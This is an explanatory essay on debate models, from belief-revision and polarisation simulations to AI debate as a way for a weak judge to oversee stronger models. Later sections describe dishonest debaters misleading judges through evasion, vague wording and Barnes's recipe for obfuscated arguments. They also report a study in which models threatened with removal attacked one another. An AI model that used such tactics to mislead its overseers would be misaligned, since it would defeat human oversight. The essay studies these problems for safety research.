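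The revision rule may explain this. Suppose the shopkeeper argues that traffic fell and most customers were passing drivers, so the shops lost trade. A listener who accepts both premises but denies the conclusion must change a belief. Early in the debate, three changes are equally small. One is to accept the conclusion, and the other two are to give up a premise that the shopkeeper also accepts. On average, the argument therefore moves the listener a third of a belief further from the shopkeeper.

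Now suppose the shopkeeper instead starts from two of the listener's beliefs, and that they agree about half of all propositions. If the listener gives up a premise, there is an even chance that the shopkeeper already rejected it, in which case they move closer together. On average, the listener now moves a third of a belief towards the shopkeeper. The listener moves away on average only if they already agree about more than three-quarters of all propositions. This rough calculation covers two people at the start of a debate, while Kopecky's debaters hear every argument in a crowd, but it gives the same ordering as his results.

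The explanation assumes that debaters are equally ready to give up any belief. A resident who has seen the traffic counts would probably accept that trade fell rather than deny that traffic fell, so the shopkeeper's argument would work as intended. In his later paper, Kopecky mentions that some changes of mind might count for more than others, but he leaves the question open.

That paper repeats the experiment with 12 debaters, who may also suspend judgement on a proposition, and varies how they start. When they started in three opposed groups, convert and undercut brought the groups much closer together, but fortify kept them almost completely divided for a long time unless new propositions entered the debate. New propositions helped because debaters took a random view on each, so they came to share some beliefs with members of other groups. When the debaters started out agreeing on 80 per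 cent of the propositions, fortify broke up this agreement and produced some of the highest divergence in the study.

Kopecky considers these debaters rational because they hold no contradictory beliefs, accept whatever follows from their beliefs by the arguments made so far, and forget nothing. In an earlier model by Singer and colleagues, rational debaters also polarised, but they could remember only seven of 500 available reasons, and they stopped polarising when given perfect memory. Kopecky's debaters polarise even though their memory is unlimited. He concludes that growing polarisation is not a reliable sign that people are reasoning badly.

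Kopecky states the contrast more strongly in the summary of his 2025 dissertation, where he says that populations polarise if debaters argue only from their own premises and depolarise if they argue from those of others. The claim about depolarisation fits the runs that began with opposed groups. In runs that began with random views, arguing from other people's premises still raised polarisation a little.

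This division has to end if the debate goes on long enough, because only one position is left at a density of 1. Kopecky continued a sample of runs towards that point. Debaters using convert usually came together well before it, while those using fortify often stayed divided until disagreement became impossible. He doubts that any real debate gets that far.

Kopecky's model does not label any position as true, so it cannot show whether any group is right. But the calculation about the shopkeeper also applies to a speaker who is right. If a listener accepts two true premises and is wrong only about the conclusion, an early argument from those premises corrects the mistake with probability 1/3 and makes the listener give up a true belief with probability 2/3. Under this revision rule, a debater who is right about everything and argues only from true premises can at first leave listeners with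 fewer true beliefs.

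## When debaters would rather not change their minds

So far, the debaters have followed assigned strategies. Handfield and colleagues also ask which strategies debaters would choose if they wanted true beliefs but disliked changing their minds. Each debater then has a reason to leave the work of finding the truth to the other, because that work involves changing one's mind.

### The price of a true belief

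A debater's payoff is

u = w·v − d.

Here v is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, and d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition. The truth weight w sets how many changes of mind a debater will accept for one more true belief. If w = 3, they will accept up to three. Dropping a belief and later returning to it counts as two changes.

A debater who refuses to debate keeps their random starting beliefs. On average half of these are true, so the debater's expected score is w·n/2, or 5.25 with three propositions and w = 3.5.

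The resident who was wrong only about traffic and refuted their own position had two true beliefs before the argument, worth 2w. Afterwards they have three or one with equal probability, which still averages two, but they have changed their mind once. If the debate ends there, their expected payoff is 2w − 1, so the argument leaves them worse off on average, however much they value truth.

Arguing is more worthwhile in longer debates. Suppose one debater is a self-critic, who uses S+S−, and their partner never makes an argument. The first refutation requires one change of mind and adds only a seventh of a true belief on average, so if the debate ends there, arguing is worthwhile only if w is above 7. If the debate lasts until the self-critic reaches the truth, they gain 1.5 true beliefs on average and change their mind about 3.6 times, so arguing is worthwhile if w is above about 2.4. With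 a continuation probability of 0.8, the threshold is about 3.4.

(The appendix to the model once describes this probability, δ, as the chance that the debate *ends* after each argument. At 0.8, that would stop most debates after a single argument. But the formulas weight the outcome after t turns by δ^t(1 − δ), which makes δ the probability of continuing.)

### When self-interest gets in the way

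For someone with these preferences, the ideal partner would first rule out every false position except the one that person holds. A single further argument would then take them straight to the truth. None of the strategies in the model is so well targeted, but debaters generally prefer partners who eliminate false positions quickly and seldom refute the debaters' own positions along the way. A short debate may not leave time for this, so a debater who cares a lot about truth may prefer a partner who challenges them at once.

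Handfield and colleagues call two strategies a cooperate–defect pair if they meet two conditions. First, both debaters do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Second, whichever strategy a debater uses, they do at least as well when their partner cooperates as when their partner defects, and better in at least one case. Such a pair creates a *cooperative dilemma* if cooperating is part of a combination of strategies with the highest average payoff, while defecting is part of an equilibrium with a lower average payoff.

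In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) distinguish three forms the dilemma can take with two strategies, based on each player's best reply. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, defecting is better whatever the other player does. In a *stag hunt*, it is best to do the same as the other player. In a *snowdrift game*, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, as when one of two stranded drivers has to dig if the other won't.

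The table gives examples for three propositions and a continuation probability of 0.8. Mutual refusal, (Exit, Exit), is an equilibrium in every row, so the third column lists only the other equilibria. The strategy labels are the same as before, with the premises first.

| Truth weight w | Highest average payoff | Other equilibrium | Dilemma (cooperate or defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both S−O−, or both O−S− | Exit with S+S+ | Prisoner's dilemma: S−O− or S+S+ |
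| 3.5 | S−O− with O+O−, or O−S− with S+S− | S+S− with S+O+ | Stag hunt: S−O− or S+O+. Snowdrift: O+O− or S+S−, against S+O+ |
| 4.5 | O+O− with O+S+, or S+S− with S+O+ | S+S− with S+O+ | Snowdrift: O+O− or S+S−, against S+O+ |
| 9.5 | Both O+O−, or both S+S− | Both S+S− | None |

The second column lists combinations in pairs because the model chooses speakers at random, so two residents who each question their own beliefs have the same debate, on average, as two who question each other's. At w = 9.5, however, only questioning their own beliefs is an equilibrium, presumably because when one resident is already questioning the other's beliefs, the other can reach the truth sooner by questioning them too.

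At w = 2.5, both residents would do well if both used S−O−. But each can do better by switching to S+S+, which means using their own beliefs to defend their own beliefs. The best reply to a partner who does that is to refuse the debate, so the two never debate, even though they could have learned something from each other.

In the stag hunt at w = 3.5, S−O− is worth using only with a partner who uses it too, so choosing it requires trust. In the snowdrift game, each resident would prefer the other to be the self-critic but will take on the role if the other won't.

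The snowdrift game at w = 4.5 is less of a dilemma than its name suggests, because the equilibrium with one self-critic already gives the debaters the highest average payoff. By the definition above, there must also be a worse equilibrium in which someone defects. It is presumably one in which both debaters choose at random, since the table omits such equilibria. Debaters who settle on the equilibrium with one self-critic do give up some accuracy, which matters to an observer who cares only about truth. At w = 9.5, the debaters value truth enough to prefer the same outcome as that observer.

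In all these examples, the cooperative strategy is better for finding the truth. Handfield and colleagues find the same pattern across a wide range of truth weights and debate lengths.

### Who argues and who holds back

Mutual refusal is always an equilibrium because one refusal ends the debate, so neither debater can change the outcome alone. To predict which equilibrium debaters will reach, Handfield and colleagues therefore remove strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If several equilibria remain, they imagine a planner who steers the debaters to the most accurate one. This makes debate look better than it otherwise might, since real debaters have no such planner. Selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs instead gives broadly similar results.

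Even with the planner's help, debaters with a low truth weight refuse to talk. They keep their initial beliefs and agree to disagree. Refusal becomes more common if debaters sometimes accept arguments that rule out the truth.

When a debate is short and both debaters care a great deal about truth, they both use S+S−. Neither can count on the other to rule out the false positions in time, so each questions their own beliefs.

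Over most of the range, one debater uses the self-critical strategy S+S− and the other free-rides with a compromising strategy such as S+O+. The free-rider still argues, from their own beliefs to something their partner believes. This refutes the free-rider's position if they had denied the conclusion, but if the two already agree about it, the free-rider doesn't have to change their mind. Until the self-critic reaches the truth, each of their own arguments forces them to change theirs. Free-riding is more attractive in longer debates, where the partner has time to rule out many false positions. Handfield and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as modest.

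### How caring more about truth can lower accuracy

In a narrow band between the range where debaters refuse and the range where one free-rides, accuracy can fall as debaters care more about truth. After removing the inferior strategies, Handfield and colleagues find no equilibrium in this band in which each debater sticks to one strategy. The equilibrium is instead *mixed*, meaning that debaters choose at random between strategies.

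An invented example shows how this can happen. The shopkeeper decides whether to press on with difficult questions or hold back, and a neighbour decides whether to argue helpfully or unhelpfully. Each cell gives the number of true beliefs out of three and the number of changes of mind.

| | Neighbour is helpful | Neighbour is unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper presses on | Shopkeeper: 3 true, 2 changes. Neighbour: 2 true, 1 change | Shopkeeper: 1 true, 1 change. Neighbour: 2 true, 0 changes |
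| Shopkeeper holds back | Shopkeeper: 2 true, 0 changes. Neighbour: 2 true, 2 changes | Shopkeeper: 1 true, 0 changes. Neighbour: 1 true, 0 changes |

If w is above 2, no cell is stable. When the neighbour is helpful, the shopkeeper wants to press on, but then the neighbour can avoid a change of mind by being unhelpful. Once the neighbour is unhelpful, the shopkeeper gains nothing by pressing on and holds back. The neighbour then has to be helpful to learn anything, and the cycle starts again.

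Each will choose at random only if both options are equally good for them. Let q be the probability that the neighbour is helpful. Pressing on gains the shopkeeper w − 2 if the neighbour is helpful and loses 1 if not, so the shopkeeper is indifferent when

q(w − 2) = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/(w − 1).

At w = 3, the neighbour is helpful half the time. At w = 5, pressing on is more tempting, so the shopkeeper is indifferent only if the neighbour is helpful a quarter of the time. By the same calculation for the neighbour, the shopkeeper presses on half the time at w = 3 and three-quarters of the time at w = 5. The expected number of true beliefs between them falls from 3.5 to 3.25 out of six, although both care more about truth at w = 5.

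Oddly, the shopkeeper's preferences determine what the neighbour does. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* (Rasmusen, 1996) illustrates this with tennis. Raising one of the receiver's payoffs to 90 doesn't change the receiver's own choice probabilities, because the receiver chooses them to stop the server from settling on a single shot, and only the server's payoffs matter for that.

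This fall in accuracy is not inevitable, although Handfield and colleagues write as if it were. They reason that the more a player wants an outcome, the more often the opponent must frustrate it, but this does not hold in every game. In a snowdrift game where both debaters mix, a higher truth weight makes it more tempting to be bold when the partner free-rides. To restore indifference, the partner has to be bold more often, which should help accuracy. Accuracy falls only in situations like the shopkeeper's, where effort is worthwhile only when the partner is helpful. It does fall in their calculations, both without errors and at a low error rate, and also when they select equilibria by payoff instead of accuracy.

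People may not mix in this way. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had people play games once and found large departures from equilibrium when they changed the payoffs. In one game, 96 per cent of the players in one role chose the option with their own highest possible payoff, compared with an equilibrium prediction of 50 per cent. But *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports that when students in Beijing played the same game for 50 rounds, players in that role came within three percentage points of the prediction.

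Departing from the equilibrium might not help. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, the players in the other role tended to anticipate the one-sided choices and respond to them. If the shopkeeper always presses on and the neighbour expects it, the neighbour is always unhelpful, and the two end up with only three true beliefs between them.

### Do debaters dislike changing their minds?

All these results depend on the cost d. Handfield and colleagues defend it by arguing that a refuted debater cannot tell which remaining position is nearest the truth. They add that a person with positive evidence for a new view could be more confident that changing their mind is progress.

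This is a good reason to expect little from a single change of mind, but it does not explain why the change itself should lower the debater's payoff. The payoff already allows for the risk of moving away from the truth, because v counts only the beliefs that turn out true. Subtracting d counts that risk twice. If nobody makes mistakes, the refuted debater also knows that their old position was false. A better reason to subtract d is that rethinking takes effort and can be unpleasant or embarrassing. Handfield and colleagues also mention the comfort and efficiency of keeping one's beliefs, which people will value differently.

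The evidence is mixed on whether language models resist changing their minds. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, about the latitudes of cities, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked again. The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 per cent when the researchers had hidden it. Seeing its first answer seemed to make the model stick to it, but the model also gave opposing advice more weight than probability theory would justify.

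In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and followed up those on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, a copy changed its answer 37 per cent of the time. The figure was 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus, so one assumption about how readily models revise is unlikely to fit them all. Of the GPT-4o answers that did not change on reconsideration, 29 per cent changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' choices without their reasons. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain of 54 correct answers is small, as is the net gain from a single refutation in the simulations.

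These experiments measure how often models change their answers, not whether they prefer to keep them. A model may also change its answer without changing its belief. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that classical models of opinion assume agents hold the views they express, and that researchers cannot assume this when a language model says it agrees.

### Wanting the truth and being paid to win

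In AI debate, neither part of the payoff w·v − d applies, because the reward depends on the judge's verdict. A debater gains nothing from learning that its opponent is right and loses nothing by privately changing its mind. Handfield and colleagues measured how closely their two debaters' payoffs rise and fall together and found a positive correlation wherever they could calculate it, so those debaters have some reason to cooperate. AI debate is zero-sum, so a debater can't free-ride by leaving the work to its opponent. The results about refusal and free-riding therefore don't carry over directly to AI debate, where the danger is that a debater wins by misleading the judge.

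Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model this danger as a game of "cheap talk", in which debaters lose nothing by sending a message. Since the reward depends on the verdict and not on which answer is true, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing about the truth from the debaters' messages. In the worst case, which resembles mutual refusal except that the debaters keep talking, the judge does no better than without a debate.

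Chen and colleagues propose rewarding both debaters for giving the judge information about the correct answer, and they prove that this does at least as well as competition. The comparison is lopsided, because they compare the worst equilibrium of competitive debate with the best equilibrium of collaboration. They acknowledge that other researchers have found cases where competitive debate is informative. Their model also leaves out the judge's ability to check a claim, which AI debate relies on to make lying a losing strategy.

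Competition can still do harm in practice. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four language models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The models' accuracy on difficult search questions was 0.20, compared with 0.24 in an ordinary group discussion, and their score for factual accuracy in persuasive essays was 0.26, compared with 0.50. They also boasted more and attacked one another. But the experiment combined competition with a threat of removal, and the researchers had not trained the models to win debates before a judge who could check their claims.

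Rewarding debaters for the truth instead is difficult in practice. Measuring how much information a message gives the judge about the correct answer requires knowing that answer, and AI debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody involved in the training knows. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by instructing their models to collaborate rather than training them on such a reward.

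## How a false argument removes the truth and how an honest debater can stop it

In the basic simulations by Handfield and colleagues, nobody has to defend the truth, because the program blocks every argument that would remove it. Real debaters have no such protection, so if they accept a false argument, it can remove the truth unless someone sees what is wrong with the argument and convinces the others.

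### What one mistake costs

Handfield and colleagues relax the rule by adding an error weight, α, between 0 and 1. When a debater's strategy allows both arguments that preserve the truth and arguments that remove it, the program picks one at random, giving each truth-removing argument α times the weight of each truth-preserving one. If every argument that fits the strategy would remove the truth, the debater makes one with probability α and otherwise passes. Setting α to 0 gives the basic model, and at α = 1 the debaters cannot tell truth-preserving arguments from truth-removing ones.

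How often a debater makes a truth-removing argument therefore depends on their strategy as well as on α. With three propositions and two premises per argument, there are eight distinct arguments, and one of them removes the truth. At α = 0.1, a debater who draws from all eight picks that one with probability 0.1/7.1, or about 1.4 per cent. A self-critic (S+S−) who is already right about all three propositions has only that argument available and makes it on 10 per cent of their turns, about seven times as often.

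The loss is permanent, even if a debater later explains exactly what was wrong with the bad argument. Debaters can still hold mostly true beliefs, but they can no longer be right about everything.

Debaters may not notice when a false argument removes the truth. Suppose one resident in the bypass dispute believes only that traffic fell, (1,0,0), and another believes only that the shops lost trade, (0,1,0). One of them argues that if traffic fell and the shops lost trade, most customers cannot have been passing drivers. Neither has to change their mind, because both already accept the conclusion, but the argument has removed the true position, (1,1,1), in which all three claims hold.

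Errors do the most harm in long debates. Almost any argument removes something false early on, but most later arguments remove nothing new, while the chance that each one removes the truth stays the same.

Suppose debaters draw arguments at random until one position is left, again with three propositions and α = 0.1. When j false positions remain, the next position removed is false with probability j/(j + 0.1). This is 98.6 per cent when seven false positions remain but only 91 per cent when one remains. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives a 78 per cent chance that the truth is the last position left.

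The truth is much less likely to survive in larger debates. With 20 propositions, one argument in eight would still remove the truth, but only about one in 53 would remove a particular neighbour of the truth (a position with a single error) and leave the truth in place. Even if arguments that remove the truth have a tenth of their normal weight, the next argument is two-thirds as likely to remove the truth as to remove a given neighbour and leave the truth in place. The chance that the truth outlasts all 20 neighbours is then about 12 per cent.

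If a self-critic's partner stays silent, a long enough debate undoes all the self-critic's progress. With three propositions, they never rule out the truth before they reach it. They then hold it for ten turns on average, argue themselves out of it, and keep refuting positions until only one is left. Their route through the eight positions doesn't depend on which one is true, so they end at the truth only one time in eight. Their average accuracy returns to 0.5, the same as if they had refused to debate. A smaller α delays this but doesn't prevent it.

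Two self-critics have the same problem. Suppose both have reached the truth while some false position is still tenable. With α = 0.1, they lose the truth before the debate ends about 29 per cent of the time if the continuation probability is 0.8, and about 91 per cent of the time if it is 0.99.

This fits what Handfield and colleagues found. Without errors, two self-critics are the most accurate pair at almost every debate length, but with errors, pairs who argue less are more accurate in long debates. Stalemate now keeps the truth from being removed, though it looked like a failure in the basic model. For example, the two residents who were stuck at (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) have no argument that can remove either position, so they can't remove the truth, whatever the error weight.

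Errors also make debaters more likely to refuse to debate. Debaters lose as much by changing their minds after a bad argument as after a good one, so the less reliable arguments are, the more debaters must care about truth for a debate to be worth having. At substantial error rates, refusal prevails across much of the range that Handfield and colleagues examined. Debaters who still take part use compromising and conservative strategies more often, especially in long debates.

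### Checking an argument before it takes effect

In the model, an argument takes effect as soon as someone makes it, and the other debater cannot object. Suppose instead that the other debater may accept the argument or challenge it. If they challenge it, a judge checks it before it takes effect and throws it out if it is flawed. Call this a *challenge rule*. Suppose also that one debater is honest, meaning here that they defend the true position with claims they believe, while their opponent tries to rule that position out.

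The honest debater can ensure that the truth survives only if they find the flaw in every argument that would remove it and never make such an argument themselves. They must also have time to point out the flaw before the argument takes effect, and the judge must recognise the flaw once they do. Under these conditions, every argument that takes effect preserves the truth. The conditions are demanding, because the truth can be lost if any of them fails even once.

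These conditions have to hold very reliably. If the honest debater finds 90 per cent of flaws, has time to raise 90 per cent of those, and convinces the judge in 90 per cent of those cases, they stop 73 per cent of truth-removing arguments. At that rate, they stop all of an opponent's five independent attempts only about 21 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping ten attempts, they would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.5 per cent.

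A judge who rejects a good argument slows elimination, but a debater can make the argument again or find another. Accepting a bad argument is worse because it can permanently eliminate the truth. A judge who wants the truth to survive should therefore reject an argument when in doubt, although a judge who rejected every argument would keep every position, true or false.

Exposing a bad argument can also help eliminate false positions. An argument rules out the true position only if its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. A judge who establishes this for a two-premise argument learns whether each of three propositions is true, which rules out seven-eighths of all positions, compared with one-eighth for a good argument of the same length. In practice, judges often learn much less because they decide something weaker, such as that the premises do not support the conclusion.

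Establishing three disputed facts is a lot to ask of a judge, since a judge who could look up any fact would have little need for a debate. Designers of debate protocols therefore make the debaters break a disputed claim into smaller ones until the judge can check what is left.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. In a small version, the limit is 16 and the correct answer is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half he says she got wrong. They repeat this with the half he picked until one number is left.

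| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True count for each half | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could choose which half to lie about, but at least one count had to be false because two true counts would have added up to the true total. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test one number. Bob's task is much harder because he has to know the true count for half the range before he can tell which half to challenge.

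*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a similar method for settling disputes about long computations. When two parties report different results, a referee guides them through a binary search to find a single step where they agree on the state of the computation before the step but not after it. The referee then carries out that step. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), if two provers give different answers to a query, the verifier checks that query and from then on trusts only the prover who was right. This works because one of the provers always tells the truth, so one false answer identifies the liar. This rule would work poorly for honest debaters who sometimes make mistakes.

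Ordinary arguments may lack the exact point of disagreement that disputes about numbers and computations have. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In theory, the honest debater could concentrate on the flaw in the other's case, but the dishonest debater often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were not reliable.

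So the researchers introduced a form of challenge rule that requires debaters to concede or dispute each objection they face. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this continues until no disputed objection remains or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge then decides the whole debate based on the final round. This made evasion harder, but dishonest debaters began to exploit vague wording, claiming to have meant whatever suited them. Barnes and colleagues responded by letting debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which could not know what the opponent had said since. A debater who had left a claim vague on purpose then risked giving inconsistent answers.

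### When defeated arguments can return

Another way to protect the truth is to let debaters restore a position that a false argument has removed. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced *argumentation frameworks*, which consist of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. An argument can lose its standing when another argument attacks it, and regain it when the attacking argument is defeated.

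For example, the residents of the town might make these arguments:

- *c*: The shops' takings fell, so they lost trade.
- *b*: The figures for takings leave out card payments, so they tell us nothing about trade.
- *a*: The shops' accountant has confirmed that the figures include card payments.

Here *b* attacks *c*, and *a* attacks *b*. Modgil and Caminada give a procedure for deciding which arguments to accept in *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, here *a*. It then rejects whatever an accepted argument attacks, here *b*. Next it accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, which restores *c*, and it continues until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the *grounded extension*. Before anyone mentioned the accountant, *b* would have defeated *c*.

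Some arguments remain undecided. Suppose one resident says the traffic counter must be faulty because a survey contradicts it, and another says the survey must be wrong because the counter contradicts it. If nobody has anything to add, the procedure neither accepts nor rejects either argument.

We can also decide whether to accept an argument by playing a game. A proponent puts the argument forward, an opponent attacks it, and they take turns attacking each other's latest move. Only the opponent may repeat an argument within a line of play. A player with no legal reply loses that line, but can go back and try a different reply to an earlier move. A *winning strategy* is a plan that wins whatever the other player does. For the proponent, this means having an answer to every attack, and to every attack on those answers, until the opponent has no legal reply.

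Modgil and Caminada state that in frameworks with finitely many arguments, the proponent has a winning strategy if and only if the argument belongs to the grounded extension. If the procedure accepted the argument, it must have rejected each attacker because of some argument it had accepted earlier, and the proponent can reply with that one. Each reply comes from an earlier stage than the last, so the proponent never repeats an argument and eventually reaches one that nothing attacks.

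Now suppose the procedure did not accept the argument. Then at least one of its attackers was not rejected, and the opponent can use it. No accepted argument attacks that attacker, so the proponent can reply only with another argument that the procedure did not accept, which the opponent can answer in the same way. The proponent cannot repeat arguments, so they eventually run out. This happens in the dispute about the counter and the survey, where the proponent of either argument would have to repeat it to continue.

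Every exchange in this game is an attack. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* describes a version that is closer to conversation and keeps the same link between winning strategies and the grounded extension. For example, the proponent says that *c* has to be the case. The opponent says that *b* can be the case, and the proponent replies that *a* has to be the case. Since nothing attacks *a*, the opponent concedes it, withdraws *b* and concedes *c*. Such a discussion can also be much shorter than the older game, which may need exponentially many moves to cover the same arguments.

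*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. One argument relies on Popov's testimony that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked. Another is that his testimony was inconsistent and therefore unreliable. A user can suspend the assumption that inconsistent testimony is unreliable and see which conclusions change.

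The theorem covers only which arguments can be defended against the others, not whether their conclusions are true. If nobody had asked the accountant, *b* would be in the grounded extension and *c* would not, even though the shops did lose trade. A false argument that nobody can answer is always accepted. An honest debater can therefore rely on the theorem only if the available arguments are enough to defend the truth. The theorem also assumes that the players agree on which arguments attack which and have as much time as they need.

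A debater with a winning strategy still has to find it, but in this setting that need not be hard. In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher show that an algorithm can classify every position in such a game as won, lost or drawn in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. A player with the full solution can avoid every blunder, the paper's term for a move that throws away a won position.

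That is possible only if the player can see the whole framework. In a courtroom, each side usually has evidence the other doesn't know about. Governatori (2013) proved in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* that choosing the right argument in such debates is NP-complete, so an efficient method for choosing it would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still unsolved in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

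### "There is" and "for all"

For hard questions, a complete map of the arguments may be too large for anyone to read. The theorem by Irving and colleagues is instead about what a judge can learn from a single line of argument.

They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If Alice may first suggest an answer x, the judge can also confirm claims of the form "there is an x that passes the check", which make up the class NP. For example, a judge who could not solve a very large sudoku could still check a completed grid.

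If Bob can reply with a y, the judge can handle claims of the form "there is an x such that, for all y, the check succeeds". Alice chooses an x that she claims works for every y, and Bob can refute her choice with a single y that makes the check fail. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

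A small formula shows how this works. Each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and Alice claims that the following statement is true:

There is an x such that, for all y, there is a z such that (x or y) is true and z differs from y.

Alice starts with x = 1, which makes "x or y" true whatever Bob chooses. Bob then chooses y, and Alice sets z to the opposite of y. She wins every time, so the statement is true.

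Now suppose Alice has to choose z before Bob chooses y:

There are an x and a z such that, for all y, (x or y) is true and z differs from y.

Whatever value Alice gives z, Bob copies it and wins, so this statement is false. In both games, the player who is right about the statement has a winning strategy. The judge only has to look at three values and check two conditions. With 40 variables there would be more than a trillion possible games, but the judge would still see only 40 values.

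The theorem follows from earlier work in which complexity theorists showed how to turn any problem in PSPACE into a statement of this alternating kind, with a polynomial-time check at the end. Alice and Bob can therefore debate the problem by choosing values for the variables. Irving and colleagues' examples include counting primes and working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns, which the debaters can do by playing the game.

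The judge does not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) combines the alternating game with a challenge rule. After the debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation by which the judge would reach a verdict. Bob either accepts it or points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes a million elementary steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. The paper proves that for essentially every problem debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

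In these results, the judge reaches the correct answer, not just the best-defended one as in the theorem about argumentation frameworks, but this requires much stronger assumptions. The question must have an exact answer that the final check can determine, and the judge must carry out the check without error or bias. The debate must allow a polynomial number of moves, which could still be far more than a person would read. Above all, both debaters must play perfectly, which in general could take unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this assumption too strong.

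Irving and colleagues present the comparison with complexity classes only as an analogy, and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, so in principle the only limits would be the debaters' abilities and how well we can train them.

### A winning strategy that nobody plays

A player can have a winning strategy and still lose. Suppose Alice opens the first game with x = 0 instead of x = 1. If Bob replies with y = 0, "x or y" is false, and the judge rejects a true statement. If Bob replies with y = 1, Alice can still win by choosing z = 0. The verdict is then correct, but only because Bob failed to exploit her mistake. In the second game, Alice can win with a false statement if she chooses x = 1 and Bob forgets to copy her z.

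The judge cannot detect any of these mistakes by checking the final values. To know whether x = 0 was a mistake, the judge would have to solve the rest of the game by working out what Bob could do next and how Alice could respond. This is easy with three variables, but with 40 it could mean examining hundreds of billions of continuations. A win is therefore good evidence for an answer only if the judge has reason to think the loser would have found a better reply if one existed.

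This is a problem even if the honest debater is as capable as the dishonest one. In the debate about primes, Alice can make up a false count in a moment, but Bob has to know the true count to choose which half to challenge. If the range is too large for either of them to count, Bob may be sure that Alice is wrong but still have to guess which half contains the error. Barnes and colleagues found the same problem in their physics debates. A dishonest debater could present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither side could feasibly locate. Under their rules, an argument stood unless the other debater could show what was wrong with it, so honest debaters could lose even when they knew it contained a mistake.

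## What honest debaters can prove with limited computing power

Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can feasibly find, are a problem for any honest debater with limited computing power. Beth Barnes, who worked on the physics debates at OpenAI, described the problem in 2020. Later debate protocols avoid it by restricting which arguments an honest debater can use to win.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

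Suppose Alice says that 8,051 is a prime number. If it were not, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 90. She therefore makes two claims, that 8,051 has no factor from 2 to 44 and that it has none from 45 to 89.

Bob knows Alice is wrong because he used a test based on Fermat's little theorem. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 2,274. The test doesn't reveal the factors, so Bob knows that one of Alice's two claims is false but not which one.

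With such a small number, Bob can try every candidate until he reaches 83. For a number with 600 digits, the test still takes only a few thousand multiplications, but there are about 10^300 candidates, and nobody has published a fast way to find a factor on an ordinary computer. If Bob guesses which half of the range to challenge in each round, he will almost certainly end at a number that is not a factor, and the judge will conclude that Alice is right. Alice doesn't need to know the factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses this example, which comes from Barnes.

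Barnes also gave a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, and after ten rounds only one claim in 1,024 is false.

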